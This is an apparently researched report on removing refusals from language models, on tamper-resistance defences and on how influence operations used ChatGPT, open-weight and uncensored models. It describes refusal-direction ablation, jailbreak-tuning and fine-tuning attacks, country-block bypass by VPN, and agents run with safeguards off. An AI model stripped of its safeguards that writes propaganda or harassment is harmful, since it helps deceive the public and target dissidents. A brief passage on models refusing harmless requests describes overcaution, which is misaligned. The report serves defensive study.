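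As a toy example with two dimensions, suppose the first coordinate represents what a request is about and the second how strongly the model is inclined to refuse it. A request for an article falsely accusing a mayor of taking bribes might be at (3, 4), and a request for an ordinary profile of the mayor at (3, 0). If someone sets the second coordinate to zero, (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), and the model still represents the subject of the request but no longer refuses it. Adding 4 to the second coordinate of the harmless request makes the model refuse to write the profile.

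Arditi and colleagues erased and strengthened the refusal direction in real models. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer after the researchers erased the direction. Llama 3, for instance, at first declined to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. With the direction erased, it wrote one that cited anonymous sources close to the administration. When the researchers strengthened the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma, for example, would not list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

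The same change can be made permanent in the weights. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, three permanently altered Qwen models complied with 78 to 84%, compared with less than 10% before. Three altered Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80% of the requests without Meta's default system prompt, a text of standing instructions that comes before every conversation, and with 4 to 23% when it was included. A system prompt is not part of the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use it.

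These results show that refusals are largely separate from the knowledge and skills stored in the same weights, so an operator can remove the refusals and keep nearly everything else. If refusing depended on the same patterns a model needs to write well, removing the refusals would ruin the writing too.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Even so, removing the safety direction caused safety refusals to collapse, while the models still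 declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. The single-direction account is therefore good enough for safety refusals, which are the ones that matter to a propagandist.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites research which found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Training a model to recognise propaganda better would not help if people remove the link between recognising it and refusing.

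Arditi and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger or proprietary models. They are also unsure what the direction represents. It could represent something like "danger" and affect refusals only indirectly.

### Nine kinds of tampering

Until recently, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose their own tests for it, so results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers break the best ones within several hundred. *TamperBench* measures tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, by applying the same tests to every model. It covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences.

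Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitate accidents by fine-tuning on harmless data. One changes all the weights, and the other trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Another kind disturbs the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the weights. The other six use harmful examples, and three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests that use a particular jailbreak.

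| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | What distinguishes it | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Sets helpfulness against refusal | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Changes all the weights | 0.82 |
| Adapter fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Links compliance to a trigger | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Uses several languages | 0.76 |
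| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Links compliance to a style of writing | 0.76 |

The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a test in which an AI grader rates each answer from 0 to 1, giving low scores to refusals and higher scores to specific, convincing answers. To measure usefulness, the researchers gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tried 40 configurations of each kind of tampering on each model, then selected the most harmful result in which the model retained at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

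The limit on lost usefulness excludes models that comply with every request but are barely useful. Without this limit, full fine-tuning produced a very compliant version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models failed, with worst scores above 0.74 for every model and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with seven or eight billion weights. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21. It uses the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues identified as a cause of ordinary jailbreaks, but training makes the model comply far more reliably than a clever prompt does. Disturbing the models' internal activity had a fairly mild effect on the larger ones. Mistral's 7B chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it already refused few harmful requests.

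In a small follow-up, larger models were no safer after adapter fine-tuning on harmful examples. Llama 3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with eight billion. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights scored 0.86, and the smaller Qwen model scored 0.81.

The exact scores depend on the grader. The average for undefended Llama 3 8B across the hostile attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76 with a different grader, although most comparisons between models came out the same way. StrongREJECT also combines six categories of harm, so the scores do not measure propaganda separately. But an influence operator's requests are probably easier to get answered than the ones in such tests, since many open-weight models write partisan posts without being altered.

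### DeepSeek-R1 and models that companies fine-tune for customers

Users can sometimes fine-tune a model without having its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have let customers submit training examples, which the company then uses to fine-tune some hosted models on its own servers. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this for FAR.AI in *Illusory Safety* (2025). They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model each company then offered for fine-tuning, and compared them with an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

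The paper's title names DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, with 70 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They tested the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, only with jailbreak prompts. It seemed somewhat less resistant to these than the other companies' models, which suggests that reasoning step by step before answering is not enough to protect a model.

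Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every harmful request, and Gemini had the highest StrongREJECT score, at 6%. After jailbreak-tuning, all four scored above 80%. The researchers also tried more than 30 versions of the attack on the DeepSeek model to look for subjects on which it might be harder to corrupt. Even the question it refused most often got an answer seven times.

OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to prevent this by screening customers' training examples, but Murphy and colleagues got harmful ones through. They say a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the hosted models, and they criticise the companies for not having one. The weakness was similar in all four models, but only the three companies with hosted models could still repair it.

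### The spread of uncensored models

An operator can also download an uncensored model, an open-weight model that someone else has already altered so that it no longer refuses. NPR reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, listed over 6,000 models altered by editing out their ability to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024. According to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, these now outnumber the models on the site that were uncensored in other ways.

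Removing safeguards has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory. He said anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Automated software can remove the safeguards in a few minutes, although large models still need more powerful machines.

The number of listings is a poor guide to misuse. Several may be versions of the same model, and some people have legitimate reasons to want one, such as police who simulate a terrorist's planning. The misuse NPR found involved pornography, scam calls and a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about research on explosives. None of it was an influence operation, but private use leaves little trace. CopyCop does run altered models, though it has had trouble with them.

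*Guardrails Under Test*, published in 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, examines nearly 2,500 responses to terrorism-related requests, which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism collected from 27 models. Overall, the models fully refused 57% of the time, but one uncensored model complied with 89% of the requests and another with 100%. Models that will help plan an attack seem unlikely to refuse to write a hostile comment about a politician.

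The evidence is thinner for the very largest models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have stripped the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, and that someone has done this to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. It is not publicly known whether the newest models of that size resist removal, because no major laboratory that publishes weights has said. A year earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in developers' public documents that they had thoroughly tested what their models could do without safeguards.

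### What a model loses with its refusals

Some altered models write worse, so an operator may have to accept lower quality to get compliance. The size of the loss depends on the method and how carefully someone applies it. Arditi and colleagues found almost no loss on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The largest Llama 3 scored 79.9% on a general knowledge test before the edit and 79.8% after. Accuracy fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On that test, the largest model from each of the five families they tested lost between 1 and 3.5 percentage points.

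They suggest that this is because TruthfulQA covers subjects close to those that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The toy example shows how such a side effect might arise. Suppose that a model's caution about false claims equals the sum of the two coordinates. Erasing the second coordinate of (3, 4) then lowers that caution from 7 to 3. A small loss of truthfulness would matter more in a medical chatbot than to a propagandist, who may want the false claim anyway.

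Fine-tuning carries a greater risk of damaging the model. One of FAR.AI's versions of the DeepSeek model refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, which made it look like the most successful version. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse, which the automated grader had missed. *Guardrails Under Test* also reports that uncensored models can behave quite differently from the originals, and that the damage is often noticeable in very large models.

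None of these studies measured whether an altered model can stay in character for months or write an article that a native speaker would believe. *TamperBench* offers only indirect evidence. When a model's score on MMLU-Pro fell by at least a tenth, its scores on tests of conversation, following instructions, mathematics and programming also fell by that much in 79 to 89% of cases, depending on the test. A careful attacker could keep the loss below a tenth. If an alteration made a tenth fewer drafts usable, each usable post would cost about 11% more to produce (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), which few operators would notice.

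### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the alterations themselves fail. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance, and it starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training software then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and measures how much of the forbidden ability comes back. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats this hundreds of times with different attacks. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

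$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In the first term, attack(θ) is the model after the simulated tampering, L<sub>TR</sub> is low when the safeguard has survived, and E is the average over the attacks. The second term is low when the untampered model has kept its ordinary abilities. It is needed because a model with random weights would resist tampering perfectly but be useless. The two λs set how much each term counts.

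The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to obstruct only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the model to spread its predictions evenly over many possible words, which makes its output on the forbidden subject uninformative, was more effective and worked throughout the simulated attack.

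TAR did well at restricting weapons-related knowledge. The researchers added it to Llama 3 8B and tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%, and the protected model averaged 35.2% after the attacks. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

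TAR did much less to protect refusals, the safeguard a propagandist would want to remove. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The protected model's conversation score also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A small campaign might consider that too poor to use, but it could download a better model without the protection.

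Independent tests have been less favourable. In *TamperBench*, the TAR-defended model released by the method's inventors lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. But even before tampering, it answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, against about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also defended three models themselves, using seven methods, and none of the methods withstood the full set of attacks. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

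Some defences slow down a weaker attacker. Against a much shorter attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack still produced scores of at least 0.82. No defence is clearly the best. An earlier summary by Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as the leading defence, but their August 2026 version no longer makes that claim.

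Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured resistance throughout an attack instead of only at the end, since a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50. At each step t they multiplied safety by capability, then added up the results over an attack of T steps:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the formula multiplies them, a model that is safe only because it has lost its capabilities gets a low score. TAR came last of 11 models, with 0.145. Another defence, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity during training to prepare it for attacks. A version of Llama 3 with this defence scored 0.321, but the nearest undefended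 Llama scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions per test the difference means little.

These defences also assume that an attacker has to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

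### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusal training leaves the forbidden ability in the model, a developer could instead try to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the total. A milder version had a second AI model review some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Even with this review, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

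The filtered models scored poorly on questions about biological threats, no better than guessing on one form of the test, and did as well as the other models on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained them on scientific texts about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted this training, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring out the knowledge either, because the models had not learned it.

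O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They think the attacker's real difficulty would be finding good material to train on. The texts and questions they used cost over $200,000 to put together, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to obtain.

A filtered model could still answer correctly when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were small and had no training as chatbots, so the results may not apply directly to a large commercial model.

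### Why filtering is unlikely to work for persuasion

O'Brien and colleagues did not test persuasion, but their hypothesis about when filtering works gives reason to doubt that it would help. They suspect that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data, but not general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Two other teams had filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak. A model may need to see some harmful text to learn to reject it.

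Persuasion is a skill that a model can learn from editorials, advertisements, sermons, court speeches, product reviews and arguments between strangers on the internet. A filter for dangerous biology can search for specialised terms, but no list of words separates persuasive texts from ordinary ones. Removing every text meant to change someone's mind would take out a large part of human writing. The resulting model would probably be less persuasive, but it would also be worse at writing job applications, student essays and fundraising letters, and few people would choose it over a competing model.

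A developer could filter out only known propaganda, such as articles from state-run fake news sites. This might make a model less likely to repeat those sites' claims unprompted. The model could still write similar articles, because propaganda uses the same techniques as honest argument.

The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found with supplied information would matter even more for influence operations. Someone who wants a weapon may hope to get missing facts from the model, but an influence operator usually knows what to say about a politician or a dissident and wants help saying it. Because the request already contains the message and the facts, a model trained on no text about the target could still turn them into fifty comments.

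The text needed to restore a missing style to a model is also cheap, because extremist manifestos, campaign posts and partisan commentary are available online in huge quantities. A propagandist would not face the $200,000 cost that might delay someone looking for expert material on biology.

Some knowledge useful to influence operations is narrow enough to filter out of training data, such as detailed descriptions of how platforms detect fake accounts. But filtering it would do more to protect platforms' defences than to limit what a model can write, and an operator could still paste the same information into a request. Filtering out propaganda could also hurt defenders, because a model trained on little of it may be worse at helping moderators recognise it.

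TAR has a similar problem because it needs examples of what the model should be unable to do. A developer can assemble these for biological weapons without including much that ordinary users need, but examples for persuasion would have to include political arguments that many users have every right to ask for.

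## What known operations used, and what they did after a refusal

Operators in published cases have rarely had to get around a model's refusals. Most asked ChatGPT for work that it did without refusing, and a few ran open-weight models on their own machines. In the two cases with the most detailed evidence, Chinese operators went ahead with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the Russian network CopyCop apparently runs altered models on its own servers.

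### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Takaichi, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user had already worked out six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- attacking her views on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents;
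- using fake accounts and real Japanese internet users to stir up anger about the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- encouraging resentment of US tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China;
- spreading cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing to it for a while. OpenAI describes no attempt to reword the request or disguise its purpose. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

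The refusal seems to have hindered the operators little. The request already contained the targets, the themes and some of the methods, so most of the plan existed before ChatGPT declined to advise on it. The programme also had plenty of people to finish the plan, since the user said there were 300 operators in one province alone.

OpenAI's evidence does not show that the operators took the plan to a Chinese model, and the staff may have finished it themselves. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Other updates said the teams regularly used AI to monitor people, profile targets, translate, write posts and do internal paperwork, mostly with models they ran locally. OpenAI could not confirm any of these claims. They describe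 the wider programme, and there is no evidence linking DeepSeek or Qwen to the Takaichi campaign.

The campaign's public traces are no more conclusive. OpenAI found no sign that its own models produced the posts. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork, labelled four of its five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody probably used another company's image model or a downloaded one. The operators' original hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was slightly unnatural Japanese, a mistake that a good model might have prevented. Someone evidently noticed, because in November accounts posting the same memes switched to a more idiomatic version. One YouTube channel used both.

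It is also unclear why someone whose colleagues had local models gave confidential reports to an American company. In June 2026, OpenAI said it was "not in a position to determine" why two other groups of Chinese operators used American models. ChatGPT may have been more convenient than the local models or better at writing, or the local models may have been less widely available than the reports suggested.

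Much of the programme needed neither kind of model. The user listed over 100 tactics, many of which depended on large numbers of accounts or on police powers. Operators claimed to have written abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government who posts on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that several lookalikes existed, but it could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. A model could have written the insults, but the harm came from the complaints and the impersonation, in which AI had a smaller part, such as making fake "screenshots" to support a complaint.

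### CopyCop's own servers

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, runs fake news sites that try to weaken support for Ukraine. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on digital threats, counts more than 300 sites that the network set up between January and September 2025 (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). The sites pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them. It names the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as supporters.

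A language model writes most of the text, but it does not appear to invent the main falsehoods. It mainly rewrites articles from real news outlets, which makes the sites look like working newspapers and gives cover to the few damaging stories. The Center and sometimes Dougan probably prepare those stories, which may come with forged documents, staged interviews or deepfakes. Of 35 sites for American readers, 29 had so far published only reworked news.

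Recorded Future used several mistakes and public remarks to piece together how CopyCop produces this text. Some articles still contained the model's notes to its operator. One from February 2025 included a note that the model could rewrite the text only with information it had up to January 2023. Such notes are strong evidence that a language model wrote the article, but hosted chatbots produce them too, so they do not show whose computer the model ran on.

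Dougan provided better clues about what he used. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that existing AI models were not much good at promoting Russian news, which he blamed on a Western bias. He wanted to train models from a Russian perspective. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. In an interview with French media that June, he said he did not rely on commercial AI services. The footage showed a script on a screen with a command to restart a program for running models on one's own machine.

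Recorded Future also found a login page at a web address it connects to Dougan. The page was for software that lets people chat with models on their own servers. According to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, the GRU paid for his AI servers.

Not all of Recorded Future's conclusions are equally certain, and its wording reflects this.

| Conclusion | Stated confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
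| CopyCop uses language models to rewrite news | Almost certain | Text left in articles |
| It runs uncensored models on its own servers | Very likely | Dougan's remarks, the script and the login page |
| The models are versions of Llama 3 | Likely | Dougan's mention of Llama and the date in the leftover text |
| It uses one or both of two particular uncensored models | "Likely" in the summary, "potentially" in the detailed analysis | The popularity of those models |

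The last conclusion is weak. The leftover text gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, but Recorded Future gives March 2023 for the Llama model it considers the closest match. It acknowledges that models often misstate their own cutoff slightly. It also refers to Llama 3 in some places and the later Llama 3.1 in others. It then picked the two most popular uncensored versions, but popularity is weak evidence of what one unusual user downloaded. If Dougan did fine-tune a model on TASS articles, he would have a version that nobody else has. The most important finding here, that CopyCop runs its own models, does not depend on identifying the exact model.

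Dougan complained about bias, which removing refusals does little to fix. Much of a model's outlook comes from pre-training, so an altered Llama will write a pro-Russian article but may still describe the war in terms Dougan dislikes. This would explain why he wanted TASS articles as well as an uncensored model. A hosted chatbot would probably have rewritten most of the news stories. By running its own models, CopyCop therefore probably gains privacy and some control over the slant, along with freedom from refusals.

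### Did the altered models cause CopyCop's mistakes?

Recorded Future thinks local, uncensored models probably make it harder for CopyCop to publish steadily without giving itself away, because removing refusals can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The operators wanted each article in JSON, a format that software can load straight into a website. In one case, the model replied that the source text was unclear and asked for more context, and the site published this reply as news.

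That explanation is plausible, but the evidence also fits simpler ones. The suspected models have only eight billion weights, and small models often fail to follow strict formats even when unaltered. Recorded Future did not test the original Llama on the same task, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of alteration. Arditi and colleagues found almost no loss of ability when they removed refusals carefully. In any case, the error reached readers because nobody checked the article. Twitter accounts made the same mistake in 2023 when they posted refusal messages from ChatGPT, an unaltered hosted model.

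The mistakes did not stop other parts of the operation from spreading the articles. Two other pro-Russian networks passed on a story from a CopyCop site about supposed Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine, even though it ended with a note about the aims of "this rewrite".

The evidence about CopyCop's use of Llama covers only text, although its fabricated stories often depend on video. Recorded Future does not identify the software used to make the videos. In April 2025, CopyCop probably made a deepfake of a 16-year-old girl falsely accusing Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. Some newer videos carry the logo of the fake news site that published them and imitate a television broadcast, an approach Recorded Future has also seen in two other Russian campaigns, Operation Overload and Doppelgänger.

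### What other operations got from ChatGPT

OpenAI has described several operations that used its hosted models for at least part of their work. The earliest in the table below is from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), and the latest two are from its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026).

| Operation and likely origin | What OpenAI's models did | Safeguard bypassed | Other tools and methods |
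|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, Russia | Video scripts, French translations, hashtags, some images | A ban from 2024 | Another company's video model, an AI newsreader |
| Trolling Stone, several countries | Articles, translations, batches of comments | None reported | Facebook pages posing as news outlets |
| No Bell, Russia | Long articles and social media posts | Probably the country block | Google's Gemini for images |
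| Fish Food, Russia | Comments, translations, business proposals, promotional videos | Probably the country block | Established channels with large followings |
| Data Center Bandwagon, China | Comments, comic strips, edited images, code, work reports | The country block | Links to genuine news stories |
| Tech and Tariffs, China | Comments, political cartoons, work reports | The country block | Related X accounts with text from elsewhere |
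| International Burke Institute, Russia | Promotional posts, logos, summaries | The country block | Copied articles, apparent machine translation |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio | The country block | Local researchers who did not know whom they worked for |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Edited articles, pitches to editors, comments, internal reports | The country block | Seven invented journalists |

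Operators bypassed login location restrictions more often than any other safeguard, and needed only a virtual private network to do it. OpenAI describes no jailbreak in its accounts of the first seven operations. Antoniuk, who covered the October cases, mentions none either, although the Russian operators got ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A request for a realistic letter or memo can look like fiction or office work if the user does not mention the deception. OpenAI publishes only selected prompts, so there may have been jailbreaks it did not report.

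Refusals were inconsistent in these cases. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying for the Data Center Bandwagon operators, who OpenAI believes worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI does not say what the operators did after the refusal. The Tech and Tariffs operators, however, produced large batches of Chinese-language comments that harassed dissidents and repeated antisemitic claims. The wording of the requests may explain the difference.

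The same group asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system to monitor online opinion, which would collect posts by "key persons", store records, analyse videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. It's difficult to judge how much this helped the operators, because advice on data storage is available in textbooks.

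Fish Food, which supplied content to the pro-Russian media network Rybar, is a useful comparison with the Takaichi case. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, such as running social media accounts and placing paid articles, and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI does not mention a refusal, but it does not explicitly say that ChatGPT complied with every request. If it did, users may be able to get help editing an existing plan even when ChatGPT would refuse to give planning advice. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had carried out the African proposals.

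Operators made more effort to avoid detection by readers and social media companies. A Trolling Stone user asked for comments that would comply with Meta's rules. Operators in both Trolling Stone and No Bell tried to remove long dashes to hide their use of AI. Someone had deleted the dashes from one No Bell article that ran on a Ghanaian website, which left garbled sentences. The people promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

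### Several models in one campaign

A ban from ChatGPT takes away only one of an operator's tools. The Stop News operators, who seem to work for a Russian marketing company, had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, which they split into two-sentence pieces. They then asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video model and to translate the whole script into French. The finished videos matched the prompts, but OpenAI could not tell which service had made them. It also could not identify the source of an AI newsreader in other videos, whose appearance changed during 2025. One French caption had a grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI thinks the error came from transcribing the audio and that no French speaker checked the result.

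The No Bell user, who wrote about African politics, asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Gemini. Later, the user had ChatGPT alter an image that apparently came from Gemini, and the altered image became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Fish Food used OpenAI's own video model, Sora, to make films promoting the Rybar brand. No published evidence suggests that either campaign needed an uncensored image model.

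Operators can also switch from one AI company's models to another's over time. OpenAI linked the personas for hire that were run on Claude to an operator it had banned in 2024, in a case it called A2Z.

### Copied articles and unwitting staff

Several of these campaigns depended more on stolen or human work than on generated text. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel. Its operators used ChatGPT to advertise its website, but nearly all the articles that OpenAI sampled there were copies, some credited to the wrong author. An article on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Another text called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light, which suggests old-fashioned machine translation.

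Using experts' names without permission gave the site authority that a chatbot could not provide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Fortune (2026) contacted another supposed contributor, who learned from the reporter that the site was using her name. Some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed.

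Dark Clark's operators ran a research platform called the Social Research Center through an invented person named Mia Clark. They employed staff in Latin America who did research in good faith, and much of what the center published was apparently the staff's original work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. OpenAI still rated the two October operations 4 and 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had reported high-impact campaigns. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

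### Agents on open-weight models

Newer cases involve AI agents, programs that use a model to operate software and complete tasks with little supervision. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel ran such agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. US officials said the operators had turned off the safeguards in most cases. People who knew about the campaigns described them as crude.

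This is the most direct public claim that influence operators have disabled safeguards on a large scale. It comes from anonymous officials, and the published account does not explain what "turned off" means. The operators might have removed the models' refusals, downloaded models that someone else had altered, or merely run them without a provider's filters. If unmodified DeepSeek or Qwen models complied with the requests, better tamper resistance would not have stopped the work.

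According to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the investigation, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, ran about 1,000 fake accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. The company used DeepSeek. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into models with weak safeguards. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked and the agents were not very successful at increasing engagement.

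The officials said in general terms that agents had opened the accounts themselves, but if Sellek is right, IntelEye bought its accounts. It matters whether agents can open accounts, because creating one that survives a platform's checks can be harder than writing its posts. The two descriptions may refer to different groups.

Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks online manipulation, reports in *More sophistication, less slop* that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts varied between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, without a major increase. The company concludes that these operators probably use AI to improve their content and are not widely using agents to create accounts.

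That does not contradict the *New York Times*, because Two Six Technologies looked at X and at two countries, while the newspaper described a few recent campaigns on several platforms, some from Iran and Israel. Meta takes the new methods seriously, and its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, described AI that could produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". A count of known fake accounts would also miss agents that imitate people well enough to escape notice.

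### Who gets caught

OpenAI can read the requests of people who use ChatGPT, but it has no view of a model running in an office in Moscow or a Chinese provincial capital. Investigators learn about local use only when someone is careless, talks about it or leaks a document. The published cases therefore exaggerate how much influence operators depend on hosted chatbots. If a share h of all operations use a hosted chatbot, investigators expose a share d<sub>h</sub> of those, and they expose a share d<sub>l</sub> of the operations that use only local models, then the hosted share of published cases is

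$$\frac{h\,d_h}{h\,d_h+(1-h)\,d_l}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 operations use a hosted chatbot and the other 80 run models locally. If investigators expose 30% of the hosted operations and 3% of the local ones, the public learns of six hosted cases and two or three local ones. About 71% of the known cases would then involve a hosted chatbot, although only 20% of all operations use one. Nobody knows the real rates, so nobody can tell from the published cases which method is more common.

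The same problem limits what anyone can learn about refusals. OpenAI knows what happened after it refused to help with the Takaichi plan because the user came back and described the campaign. If the user had moved to a local DeepSeek model and stayed there, OpenAI would have seen the account go inactive, just as it would have if the user had given up. The available example involves an operator who returned to the service after a refusal, and such operators may be unusually careless.

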